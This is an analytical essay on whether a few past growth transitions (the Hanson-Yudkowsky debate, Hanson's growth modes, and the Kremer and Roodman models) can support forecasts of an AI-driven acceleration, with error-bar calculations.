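# Can a Handful of Past Transitions Support a Law of Accelerating Optimization?

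## Which past transitions are meant, and what law are they said to show?

The argument from past transitions is a way of forecasting how advanced AI will change the world by looking at the few times in the history of life and humanity when the pace of change rose sharply. A transition here is an event after which a new or altered design process, or a new kind of economy, drives faster change. The usual examples are the first molecules that copied themselves, sex, brains, human culture, farming and industry. Several writers expect AI to be the next transition, and some use the earlier ones to estimate when it will come and how fast change will be afterwards.

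Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave the argument most of its present form. They debated it in 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly). Early on, Hanson listed points he thought they agreed on, including that long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, but only weakly. Yudkowsky did not dispute this, so both men started from a claim much weaker than a law. They disagreed about which events belong in the comparison.

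### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky set out his version in a June 2008 essay, "Optimization and the Singularity", which the debate book reprints under a slightly different title. It rests on the idea of an optimization process, which finds rare, effective designs in a large space of possibilities. If a car's parts were put together at random, the result would almost never roll, so whatever produced the car found one of the very few arrangements that work. Human engineers find such designs by thinking, while natural selection finds them without thought, because variants that copy themselves better become more common and then vary again. Yudkowsky treats both as approximate cases, since neither evolution nor a human being pursues one consistent goal.

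He then separates the object level from the meta level. The object level consists of the designs a process produces, such as cats, butterflies and dinosaurs. The meta level is the process itself, which for much of biology consists of copying, mutation and selection. A cat is far more complicated than that cycle but doesn't change it. Even a cat's brain, which learns all its life, adds almost nothing lasting, because the learning dies with the cat. His standard exception is sexual recombination, which evolved and then changed how evolution works by adding mating and the shuffling of two parents' genes to the cycle.

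Human history divides the same way. Technologies and scientific theories are at the object level. Each makes others easier to find, but the brains that find them have the same main parts as the brains of the first farmers. Writing and the scientific method are at the meta level because they change how people think, but Yudkowsky considers their effect shallow. For example, the first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rebuild their own brain to follow it.

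Yudkowsky calls the meta level in all these cases "protected," meaning that the products of the process hardly ever rewrite the process. When they do, he says, a new epoch begins and everything speeds up. An AI that could redesign its own program would have no protected level doing any of the optimizing. Yudkowsky therefore sees such an AI as a break with the whole record since the first replicator (the first molecule, or set of molecules, to copy itself). He said during the debate that the only event he would compare it to in size was the dawn of life, and that even this comparison gave no basis for extrapolating.

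Yudkowsky's list, pieced together from several posts, runs from natural selection through cells and DNA, sex, human intelligence with its accumulating culture, and writing and science to self-improving AI. *Life's Story Continues* (2008) goes through the biological entries one at a time, and the distinction between meta-level and object-level changes soon becomes hard to apply. Cells leave the cycle of mutation and selection much as it was, but they tie a set of genes to a common fate and open up a huge range of new designs, so whether they count as a meta-level change is, he wrote, "a matter of taste". DNA qualifies more easily because it stores information more faithfully, which lets evolution keep more of it. Multicellular animals also opened a vast new region of designs, but he classed them as an object-level change.

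### Hanson's list

Hanson starts from growth curves. In an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he tried to describe two million years of world product, the total value of what people produce, with as few curves as possible. He found a good fit with a handful of growth modes, periods in which some quantity doubles at a roughly fixed interval. He named three of them hunting, farming and industry, and placed the slow growth of animal brains before them as a reference point.

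A decade later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson extended the series back to the Big Bang and listed five eras: the universe, brains, hunting, farming and industry. The quantity that doubles changes from the size of the universe to the size of brains, then to the human population and, in the industrial era, to world product. Hanson called the two oldest eras very speculative, so he counted the next transition as the third for anyone who trusts only the switches to farming and industry, and as the fifth for anyone who accepts all five eras.

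An innovation makes this list only if it lastingly changes the overall growth rate. Most famous inventions, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, arrived within an era and left its growth rate about the same. Hanson later revised the list in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) to natural selection, culture, farming and industry. He dropped the universe and used brain growth only to illustrate the pace under natural selection. He added that sex, language, writing and electronic computing did not seem to change the growth rate at the time, though they may have been necessary preparation.

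Put side by side, the lists look like this:

| Event | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the early universe | No entry: nothing was searching for designs | An era in 2008, gone by 2022 |
| First replicator and natural selection | The start of all optimization | No entry in 2008, first on the 2022 list |
| Cells and DNA | Meta-level changes, cells arguably | No entry |
| Sex | The model case of a meta-level change | No entry: no visible change in growth |
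| Animal brains, about 600 million years ago | No entry: evolution worked as before | An era in 2008 |
| Humans, about 2 million years ago | A new optimization process | An era |
| Farming, about 10,000 years ago | Important for what it led to | An era |
| Writing and science | Shallow meta-level changes | Writing: no entry. Science: a possible cause of industry |
| Industry, the last few centuries | No entry of its own | An era |
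| Next | Self-improving AI | A faster growth mode, in 2008 most likely from machine intelligence |

In 2008, the arrival of humans was the only event clearly on both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's lists of transitions. Yudkowsky uses sex to explain what a transition is, while Hanson gives it as an example of something that was not one. Hanson also saw the roughly nine billion years before life on Earth as an era of growth. Yudkowsky thought little happened in that time, because a star that burned long and bright passed none of its qualities on to the next star.

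The mismatch arises because Hanson and Yudkowsky are trying to measure different things. Hanson looks at realized capability, in practice population and resource use. Yudkowsky wrote in the debate that he wanted to measure how fast optimization produces information, and that counts of people, wolves or bushels of grain could be a poor guide to it. Suppose a new kind of wolf spends 10 percent more energy a day and hunts 20 percent better. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones and the total number of wolves falls, even though evolution has found a better design. To gauge the effect of a change such as sexual reproduction, Yudkowsky would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to displace an old one, which is much harder to determine from fossils.

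Farming shows the difference best. Hanson includes it because the human population began to double hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when listing major innovations. When pressed, he gave an account in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) in which the crops themselves matter rather little. He doubted that a hundred times as many people, without writing, did a hundred times as much useful thinking. But in his view, settled farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing, while surplus food supported people who could spend a lifetime on one subject. Both men say that farming sped up history, but their reasons have little in common, and a tally that recorded only their agreement would hide this.

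### Four different claims

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which AI sharply speeds up growth. People who cite these transitions as evidence that the takeoff will be fast may be making any of four claims, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim is that enormous speed-ups are possible. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) argues this through a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans and have never met an intelligence, their own included. One predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries. The other objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that evolution needs ages for far smaller jobs. The objection is sensible, but the prediction turns out to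 be right. When a reader asked whether this was just a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was, and added that if it proved anything the debate would be over. He meant it to counter the habit of dismissing forecasts because they sound absurd. Another reader observed that the story bears on whether such a speed-up is possible, not on how probable it is, which seems right. One good case is enough to support a claim of possibility, so having only a few past transitions doesn't weaken it.

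Hanson makes the somewhat stronger claim that each era has been faster than the last, and Yudkowsky makes it in looser terms. One can hold this claim without a theory of why it is true. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes an "ignorance perspective" in which someone who distrusts every detailed model of economic growth still knows that the pace has risen a great deal over history, and should therefore give explosive growth some unspecified probability. The claim is about eras rather than decades. Hanson noted in 2008 that world product had grown fairly steadily since 1950, which gave little support to the popular idea that growth had been accelerating lately.

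Hanson makes the further claim that the speed-ups have a regular size and come at regular intervals. This is the version that would deserve to be called a law, because it yields numbers. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil defends a different law of accelerating change.) To make a forecast, Hanson assumes that two quantities are similar from one transition to the next: how many times faster the economy doubles in the new mode, and how much it grows before the following switch. He treats past values as samples of the future value. Since the earlier switches each multiplied the pace by roughly 60 to 250, he expects the next to do the same. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Karnofsky calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster mode could follow.

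Hanson argues that a dramatic change within a century is hard to avoid if one takes the sequence of modes seriously and if the next transition resembles the old ones. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of that somewhere between a quarter and a half. That is too much doubt for a law of nature, and his position is closer to saying that a pattern in four or five cases is better than no guide, and he thinks it would be foolish to ignore.

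Yudkowsky rejects the numerical version. He wrote in "Optimization and the Singularity" that analogies from the history of optimization are at best good for "qualitative predictions", and he objected to extending the graph of biological and economic growth past the arrival of self-improving AI. That graph plots the products of optimization against time, and he thought it should plot them against the amount of optimization put in. If the next big invention were a series of drugs worth five IQ points each, he could believe that the economy would come to double about every seven years. If it were an AI rewriting itself at the speed of transistors, he saw no reason for growth to stop at one doubling a month. He therefore thought a forecast of one-month doubling in either case would be far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI.

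Yudkowsky was just as guarded in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), where he said that things should speed up at a certain point but declined to say by how much. It would therefore be a mistake to credit him with a quantitative law of acceleration. Readers saw straight away that a prediction of faster change with no date or size is very hard to refute.

The last claim is that changes at the meta level cause the speed-ups. Hanson and Yudkowsky can both sound as if they accept this, but they define such changes differently. Hanson's *Meta Is Max* (2008) argues that the innovations with by far the greatest effect have been meta-innovations, and that the first farmers were hardly better than their ancestors at getting food but were better at improving. He defines a meta-innovation as one that changes how fast other innovations accumulate, which makes it close to a truism that meta-innovations cause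 speed-ups. His more substantive finding is that only about four events qualify. Yudkowsky defines a meta-level change by its structure. He counts sex as one because of what it did to the cycle of selection, regardless of what happened to the pace afterwards, so under his definition the claim that meta-level changes cause speed-ups could be false.

Yudkowsky allows exceptions to the link between meta-level changes and speed-ups. When Hanson labelled his view "meta-level determinism", Yudkowsky replied in *Life's Story Continues* that some object-level innovations are huge, and that progress can accelerate exponentially with no change at the meta level, because each discovery makes further ones easier to reach. He described his thesis as, roughly, that we should look at how much happened without an optimizer that improves itself and then imagine adding one. Hanson wondered why anyone should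 expect a future meta-level change to bring a speed-up if past speed-ups and meta-level changes need not coincide.

### What the cases have to carry

Hanson's forecast is an outside view, meaning that it relies on the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with the advice to test detailed, inside reasoning against such base rates. An outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. For house renovations or software projects, the class is large and few people dispute what belongs in it. Yudkowsky objects that when something is really new, people argue over which cases are similar instead of forecasting. Hanson answers that everything is new at some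 point, and that economists have spent decades finding out which features of growing systems are worth comparing.

Three doubts follow, and they weaken some of the four claims more than others. The simplest is that there are too few cases. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Brian Holtz objected that a model of this kind pointed to "just two particular transitions in all of human history" and asked how anyone could infer from them a coherent series with a simple formula. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that a forecast needs some model. Both points seem fair. Together they leave a speed-up possible but make its regular size and timing much harder to support. Yudkowsky's causal story has no more cases behind it, since he conceded a sample size of one for the leap from primate to human intelligence.

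A second doubt is that people chose the cases in hindsight. One reader of *The Weak Inside View* said that the four shifts on Hanson's list were only a selection, and suggested adding multicellular life, sex, the first tools and writing. Another answered that Hanson was using the best hard data available and that those events do not show up in it. A third replied that they happened before the data begin. There is also a risk of circularity, because a forecaster who lists only events that sped things up will end up with a list of accelerations.

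The remaining doubt is whether an observation selection effect distorts the evidence. This kind of distortion arises when evidence can be seen only if observers exist to see it. No one would be around to study the history of a planet where the first replicator never formed, or where brains never got past the level of a cat's. However unlikely those early transitions were, every observer who looks back will find that their own ancestors went through them.

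## What forecast do the growth eras give, and how wide is its error?

Nearly all the numbers behind Hanson's claim of regular speed-ups come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he drafted in 1998 and revised several times in 2000.

### Fitting the curve

Hanson worked with 54 estimates of world product, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) explains that he combined estimates of world population with estimates of income per head. Nobody recorded average incomes in 5000 B.C., so he inferred them from population growth, using a simple relation between the two that seems to hold when people are poor. The early estimates of world product are therefore derived mostly from population estimates.

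De Long had relied on speculative figures from 1960 for the time before 10,000 B.C. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates based on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 B.C. The hunting era covers more than 99 percent of those two million years, and its growth rate depends on those two estimates and the population figure for 10,000 B.C.

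Hanson first tried a sum of exponentials, each with its own fixed doubling time. A slow term that starts large dominates until a faster one that started tiny overtakes it, which marks a new era. Four terms fitted well, with an average error of 1.8 percent by his measure. Their doubling times were 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years, and the last three terms became dominant in 4700 B.C., 1730 and 1903.

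Roodman points out that this model oddly implies that every later kind of growth was already under way among our ape-like ancestors and merely took time to become visible. If the model is taken literally, the 15-year term would have begun two million years ago as a fraction of one person's output with some 40,000 zeros after the decimal point. Hanson reads the model more loosely, suggesting that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

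Hanson could make sense of three of the terms but not of the one with the 58-year doubling time. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

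C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how sharp the transition is. When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. When a is very large, C is whichever of x and y is bigger, so growth switches at once to the faster mode. The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a is close to zero, those weights barely change even as y quickly overtakes x, so the transition is extremely slow.

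Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a power below 1 as a sign that the two helped each other. The fitted power is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. With these powers, growth takes about 2,400 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the way to the farming rate, and about 430 years for the industrial rate.

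Three modes were now enough for the forecast, with the earlier growth of animal brains as a reference point. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brains doubled relative to body size (body volume to the power of two thirds) about every 50 million. Together, these rates make the largest brain double in size about every 34 million years. The table gives each speed-up as the number of times the doubling time halved, so seven halvings mean a speed-up factor of 2^7, or 128.

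| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Began to dominate | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | Unknown | 550 million B.C. | About 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 7.3 halvings (about 150-fold) | 2 million B.C. | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.9 halvings (about 250-fold) | 4856 B.C. | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 7.2 halvings (about 145-fold) | A.D. 2020 | More than 9.2 |

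The last row puzzled an early reader, the programmer Hal Finney. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), he asked how industry could still be smaller than the old economy when farmers were such a small share of the American population, and whether an economy could really keep doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson replied under the same title (2000) that the world was still in the middle of the transition, where growth is only half of what it will be at the end. A doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century was therefore consistent with the model.

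That answer can now be checked, a quarter of a century later. The fitted curve implies that world product should grow by a little under 6 percent in 2026, on its way to nearly 12 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Part of the gap comes from the data. De Long's preferred series multiplies modern output by an extra factor of four to account for better products since 1800, which adds about 0.7 points a year. Even so, growth has not sped up as the curve requires. The 6.3-year doubling time is still an extrapolation, although Hanson uses it both as one of his past cases and as the starting point for the next era.

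### From past eras to the next one

Hanson uses the past eras as samples of the next one by assuming that the speed-ups and the numbers of doublings come from distributions that never change.

In the CES model, dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson, who prefers this model, called the result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the four-term model, the same calculation gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The longest is 80 times the shortest, compared with less than twice in the CES model.

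The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but the data provide little basis for making it. Both models have the same number of free parameters, and the CES model reduces the total squared error by 8.5 percent. If the 54 errors were independent, that would favor it by about 11 to 1. But Hanson says that the main errors come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighboring errors tend to be in the same direction and the true advantage is smaller.

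Hanson illustrated such a transition using an example with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks that first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

To date the transition, Hanson asked when the industrial era would end if it lasted for as many doublings as an earlier era. The four-term model gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, with the last date based on animal brains. The CES model gave 1976 and 1996 from the two earlier human eras, and 2072 from brains. When he counted only the doublings that occurred while a mode was dominant, the three CES dates moved to 2067, 2075 and 2120.

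Three of these ten dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, have passed without a new growth mode. All three had passed before Hanson revised the paper in 2000, so they don't count as failed predictions. The first date that could test the method is 2032. The three past dates still weaken the argument about timing. On the first way of counting, the industrial era in his preferred model had already outlasted both human precedents, so only brain growth gave a future date.

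The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum gives a simpler version of the forecast. Hunting lasted for nine doublings, farming for seven, and industry had so far gone through ten, so the next transition seemed "already overdue". If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the transition would come by around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098, so the 2075 date seems to depend on growth continuing to speed up. At 3.1 percent growth a year, each doubling takes about 23 years, and the sixth would end in the 2140s.

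The article's forecast of speed has a similar problem. From the past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, Hanson concluded that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. To get his figures, one must start from the doubling time of about six years, which the industrial economy has not reached.

The headline forecast has also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) first predicted a doubling time between one month and four years, to arrive within about 50 years. By 2000 his preferred model gave one to two weeks. In 2004 he predicted seven to sixteen days, starting within about seventy years, in an essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. Later, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on his blog Overcoming Bias, he settled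 on a month or less, within roughly a century. No new transition happened in that time. Changes to the model and the prehistoric data lowered the upper end from four years to about two weeks, a much bigger shift than his ranges would lead one to expect.

### The missing error bar

Hanson lists the sample values but doesn't calculate how far the next one could fall outside them. If the three past speed-ups and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the next is equally likely to be the smallest, second smallest, second largest or largest of the four. It therefore has only a 50 percent chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the past three, and the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks has the same chance of being right, even if all of Hanson's assumptions hold.

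A wider range, one that should contain the next value 95 percent of the time, does need a shape. The usual choice is to treat the speed-ups, measured in halvings, as independent draws from one normal distribution. The range is then the average of the past values, plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past values and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. The 1 under the root allows for the scatter of the new value, and 1/n allows for error in the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It would be 1.96 if there were a great many cases, but with three it is 4.30, because three values are a very poor guide to how much such values vary.

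For 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, the average is 7.47 and the standard deviation is 0.38, so the range runs from about 5.6 to 9.3 halvings. Growth would become roughly 50 to 650 times faster, with a new doubling time between three and a half days and seven weeks. This range is far wider than Hanson's, but if the numbers could be trusted, even three of them would imply extremely fast growth after the next transition.

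But the narrowness depends on three numbers that happen to lie close together, and reasonable changes to the inputs pull them apart:

| Speed-ups used | Halvings | 95% range for the next | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES model | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 5.6 to 9.3 | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |
| CES model, human eras only | 7.9, 7.2 | -0.2 to 15.3 | 85 minutes to 7 years |
| CES model, draft of March 2000 | 3.4, 7.2, 7.2 | -5.0 to 16.8 | 28 minutes to 200 years |
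| CES model, hunting era a tenth as long | 10.6, 4.6, 7.2 | -7.6 to 22.5 | Half a minute to 1,200 years |
| Four-term model | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | -5.0 to 15.5 | 3 hours to 480 years |
| Four-term model, industry as one transition | 7.2, 8.1, 5.8 | 1.3 to 12.8 | 19 hours to 6 years |

A negative number of halvings means a slowdown. The second row leaves out the step from animal brains to hunting, which compares brain size with the size of an economy. Hanson himself says the two aren't directly comparable. Without that step, two cases remain, t rises to 12.7, and the range runs from no speed-up to a speed-up of about 39,000 times.

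The third row uses the table that Finney quoted from the March 2000 draft. That draft still used the older population figures, and its curve had two slow modes before farming, with a speed-up of only 3.4 halvings between them. Three weeks later, Hanson's announcement of a revision (2000) described newer prehistoric estimates and added animal brains as an earlier mode, "if we count" them. In the revision, 7.3 replaced the odd value of 3.4. Hanson had good reason to prefer newer genetic evidence to forty-year-old guesses, but the even spacing that makes the forecast look precise appeared only after he changed a few of the least certain data points and added a case of a different kind.

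The fourth row reflects Ege Erdil's point in the essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, discussed below, that the hunting era may have begun around 200,000 B.C. rather than two million years ago. If the era was ten times shorter but had the same number of doublings, the step into hunting was much larger and the step out of it much smaller.

The four-term model splits the industrial transition into two steps, one of 3.9 halvings in the eighteenth century and another of 1.9 around 1900. Hanson thinks the term between them has no clear meaning, which makes it hard to defend treating them as two independent cases, so the last row merges them. The range then no longer includes a slowdown, but the new doubling time could still be anything from less than a day to six years.

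A forecaster who knows anything about factories or physics would rule out the most extreme figures, such as an economy that doubles every half minute. These figures come from applying a standard formula to two or three scattered numbers. The ranges also include slowdowns, which is awkward because Hanson counts only speed-ups as transitions. The table does show that the precision of any narrower forecast must come from something other than the past speed-ups. Some sources of error are missing from the ranges, because they are calculated as if every fitted speed-up were exact and the eras were real units.

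The forecast of the next speed-up is very uncertain, even though the series has 54 data points. Those points help to estimate the growth rate within each era, and more of them would improve that estimate. But the forecast depends on how much speed-ups vary from one transition to another, and the series contains only two transitions, or three if brains are included. Similarly, measuring two people's heights a thousand times would give two very accurate heights but almost no idea of how tall the next person will be.

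Hanson tested his method using only the figures up to 1900. The four-term model predicts that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The CES model predicts 22-fold, mainly because it puts the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that such models predict growth rates better than timing. The 35-fold prediction is impressive, but the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the curve can follow a transition once it has started, but not that it could have predicted one.

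### How long until the next transition?

Forecasting when the current era will end requires a different kind of model, because the era's length so far is also evidence. Erdil's *Phase transitions and AGI*, written for an essay contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, assumes that transitions arrive at random, so an era has the same chance of ending in each doubling of world product, however many doublings it has already lasted. That chance is unknown, so Erdil starts from a standard prior meant to favor no particular value and updates it on Hanson's figures of 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming (the four-term and CES fits give 7.5 or 7.6 for farming). He then accounts for industry having lasted about ten doublings without ending.

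Erdil worked out the results by simulation, but they also follow from a short formula. The three figures add up to 26.4, and the probability that the industrial era lasts for at least x more doublings is

(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The formula gives a 0.86 probability of no transition during the next two doublings, and so a 14 percent chance of one, which matches Erdil's figure. He assumes the economy doubles about every 20 years, so the 14 percent applies to roughly the next 40 years. His median of around seven doublings comes from a simpler version with a fixed 10 percent chance per doubling. The full formula gives a median of about eleven doublings, or about 220 years.

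The uncertainty is again very wide, with the middle 95 percent of the distribution running from a third of a doubling to about 140 doublings, or from seven years to 2,800 at 20 years per doubling. The chance of an early transition is much more stable than this range suggests. Adding the 16 doublings of brain growth as a third case lowers it only from 14 to 13 percent.

The forecast is more sensitive to the assumption about how eras end. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, in which very long eras are much more common. Under that assumption, the same data give about a 5 percent chance that the current era ends within two doublings, and a median wait of about 175 doublings. He prefers the first model because a very long series of economic doublings would run into physical limits. This is a sensible reason, but it comes from physics and not from the record of past eras.

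Hanson would object to the assumption that eras end at random. He sees similar numbers of doublings in each era and suspects a regularity. If he is right, an era that has already gone through ten doublings would be due to end. If eras did end at random, two of them would have doubling counts as close as 8.9 and 7.5 only about 9 percent of the time. That is mild evidence of regularity, but the 16 doublings of brain growth count against it.

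Erdil uses his result to work out how strong other evidence must be to change the forecast. Raising the probability of a transition within two doublings from 14 percent to 50 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about six, meaning that the evidence must be about six times as likely if a transition is that close as if it isn't. Erdil thought the AI progress he had seen when he wrote fell far short of this. His judgment of AI is now more dated than his arithmetic. A factor of six is not very large, so strong direct evidence about AI could easily outweigh a prior of this kind.

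He adds that a calm economy is only weak evidence that no transition is near. Past transitions came with less than half a doubling time of warning, which today would be under ten years. In 1400, for example, industry was not growing unusually fast compared with anything else.

### Is a poor guide better than none?

In the final abstract of his paper, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days within the next century. He thought it foolish to ignore the pattern, but wrote in 2008 that we would also be fools to confidently expect every pattern to continue. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

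Hanson also argues that the forecast's strangeness should not count heavily against it, since the same method's predictions would have sounded just as absurd before earlier transitions. His numbers allow a rough test. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known the growth rates of brains, hunting and farming. Applying the two earlier speed-ups to farming's doubling time of 909 years would have given a new doubling time of about four to six years. The economy came to double about every 15 years, so this forecast would have been too fast by a factor of three or four. A forecast of continued farming growth would have been too slow by a factor of 60.

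The same person would have predicted the date of the industrial transition badly. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, the transition would have come about 1,200 years later than it did, and if farming had lasted for as many as brain growth, more than 7,000 years later. This is one test, and the people who defined the eras already knew what had happened. It provides some evidence for the point that matters most to Hanson, that the next mode could be far faster than anyone living in the present one would expect, but very little about when that mode will begin.

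## Were there separate jumps, or one continuous acceleration?

Hanson's forecast treats the arrivals of farming and industry as separate events, each with a measurable speed-up. In a rival model, growth accelerates continuously because a larger economy grows faster, and farming and industry are periods when the curve ran somewhat above its trend. If the rival model is right, the past speed-up factors only reflect where someone chose to divide a smooth curve, so they are not a sample from which to predict the next one.

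### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the rival model its standard form in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combined two older ideas. The first is that an invention costs the same however many people use it, so a population with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology in a poor society produces more people instead of richer people, because the population grows until income falls back to the level at which births balance deaths.

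The derivation is short. Let p be the population and A the level of technology, and let the amount of land stay fixed. Output is

Y = A × p^α

where α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A × p^(α − 1). If Malthus is right, this income stays constant, so whenever A rises, p must rise enough to cancel the gain. This makes the population grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two thirds. Technology itself grows at a rate of g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person. Combining the two gives

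growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

Exponential growth has a constant rate, while in hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the size of what grows, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday, November 13, 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

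Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million B.C. to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The acceleration also began long before industrialization. Average growth was below 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 B.C., 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Kremer found no break from the smooth curve in the full series, but he could find one around 1800 when he ended the data at 1960.

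His other test compared isolated populations. When the last ice age ended, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If all five regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest should have advanced fastest. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then the hunter-gatherers of Australia, then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four surviving populations and 1 in 120 for all five.

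The numbers fit less well than the ranking. Kremer chose the strength of the feedback to make the model match the Old World's density in 1500. The model then correctly predicted almost no increase in Australia or Tasmania, but it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, where the estimate is 0.36. It also needed a feedback more than six times as strong as the one in his world data. Kremer thought differences in land quality and errors in the starting population might explain part of this.

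The ranking is still good evidence that size helps, though a large landmass may have helped in other ways, such as offering more wild plants and animals to domesticate. It is much weaker evidence about whether growth was smooth, because larger populations could produce more ideas and still advance in bursts.

Erdil also objected that the industrial revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands rather than in China or India, which had far more people. Kremer's model allows for this, because it links ideas to the number of people in contact with one another. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, whatever its own population. The model therefore doesn't predict that the most populous country should industrialize first, though it cannot explain why industry began where it did.

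### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's equation describes a single path, whereas real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions that affect everything afterwards. Roodman, whose technical paper dates from 2020, built a version with chance in it. Leaving out some technical detail, it is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where y is gross world product, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ allows for decay. The important number is B. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. Any value above 0 makes growth accelerate toward infinity.

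Using data from 10,000 B.C. to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the real values fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. Infinite output was practically certain in the model, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make it merely possible. He doesn't expect infinite output, since it would break the laws of physics, but he takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could accelerate sharply or collapse.

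The good fit depends partly on the starting date. When Roodman fitted the model to data starting a million years ago, it implied a 98 percent chance that humanity would never take off. He prefers to start in 10,000 B.C., partly because language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. That choice is sensible, but it means the best smooth model begins after an event he regards as a structural break.

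To test whether the industrial revolution was also a break, Roodman fitted the model only to data before a given date and calculated where the next value fell in the model's predicted range. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the prediction based on data up to 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included the earlier rapid growth. If the model were correct, the chance of three particular values all being that high would be one in a thousand. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that the model is too simple to fit it.

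### How good are the numbers?

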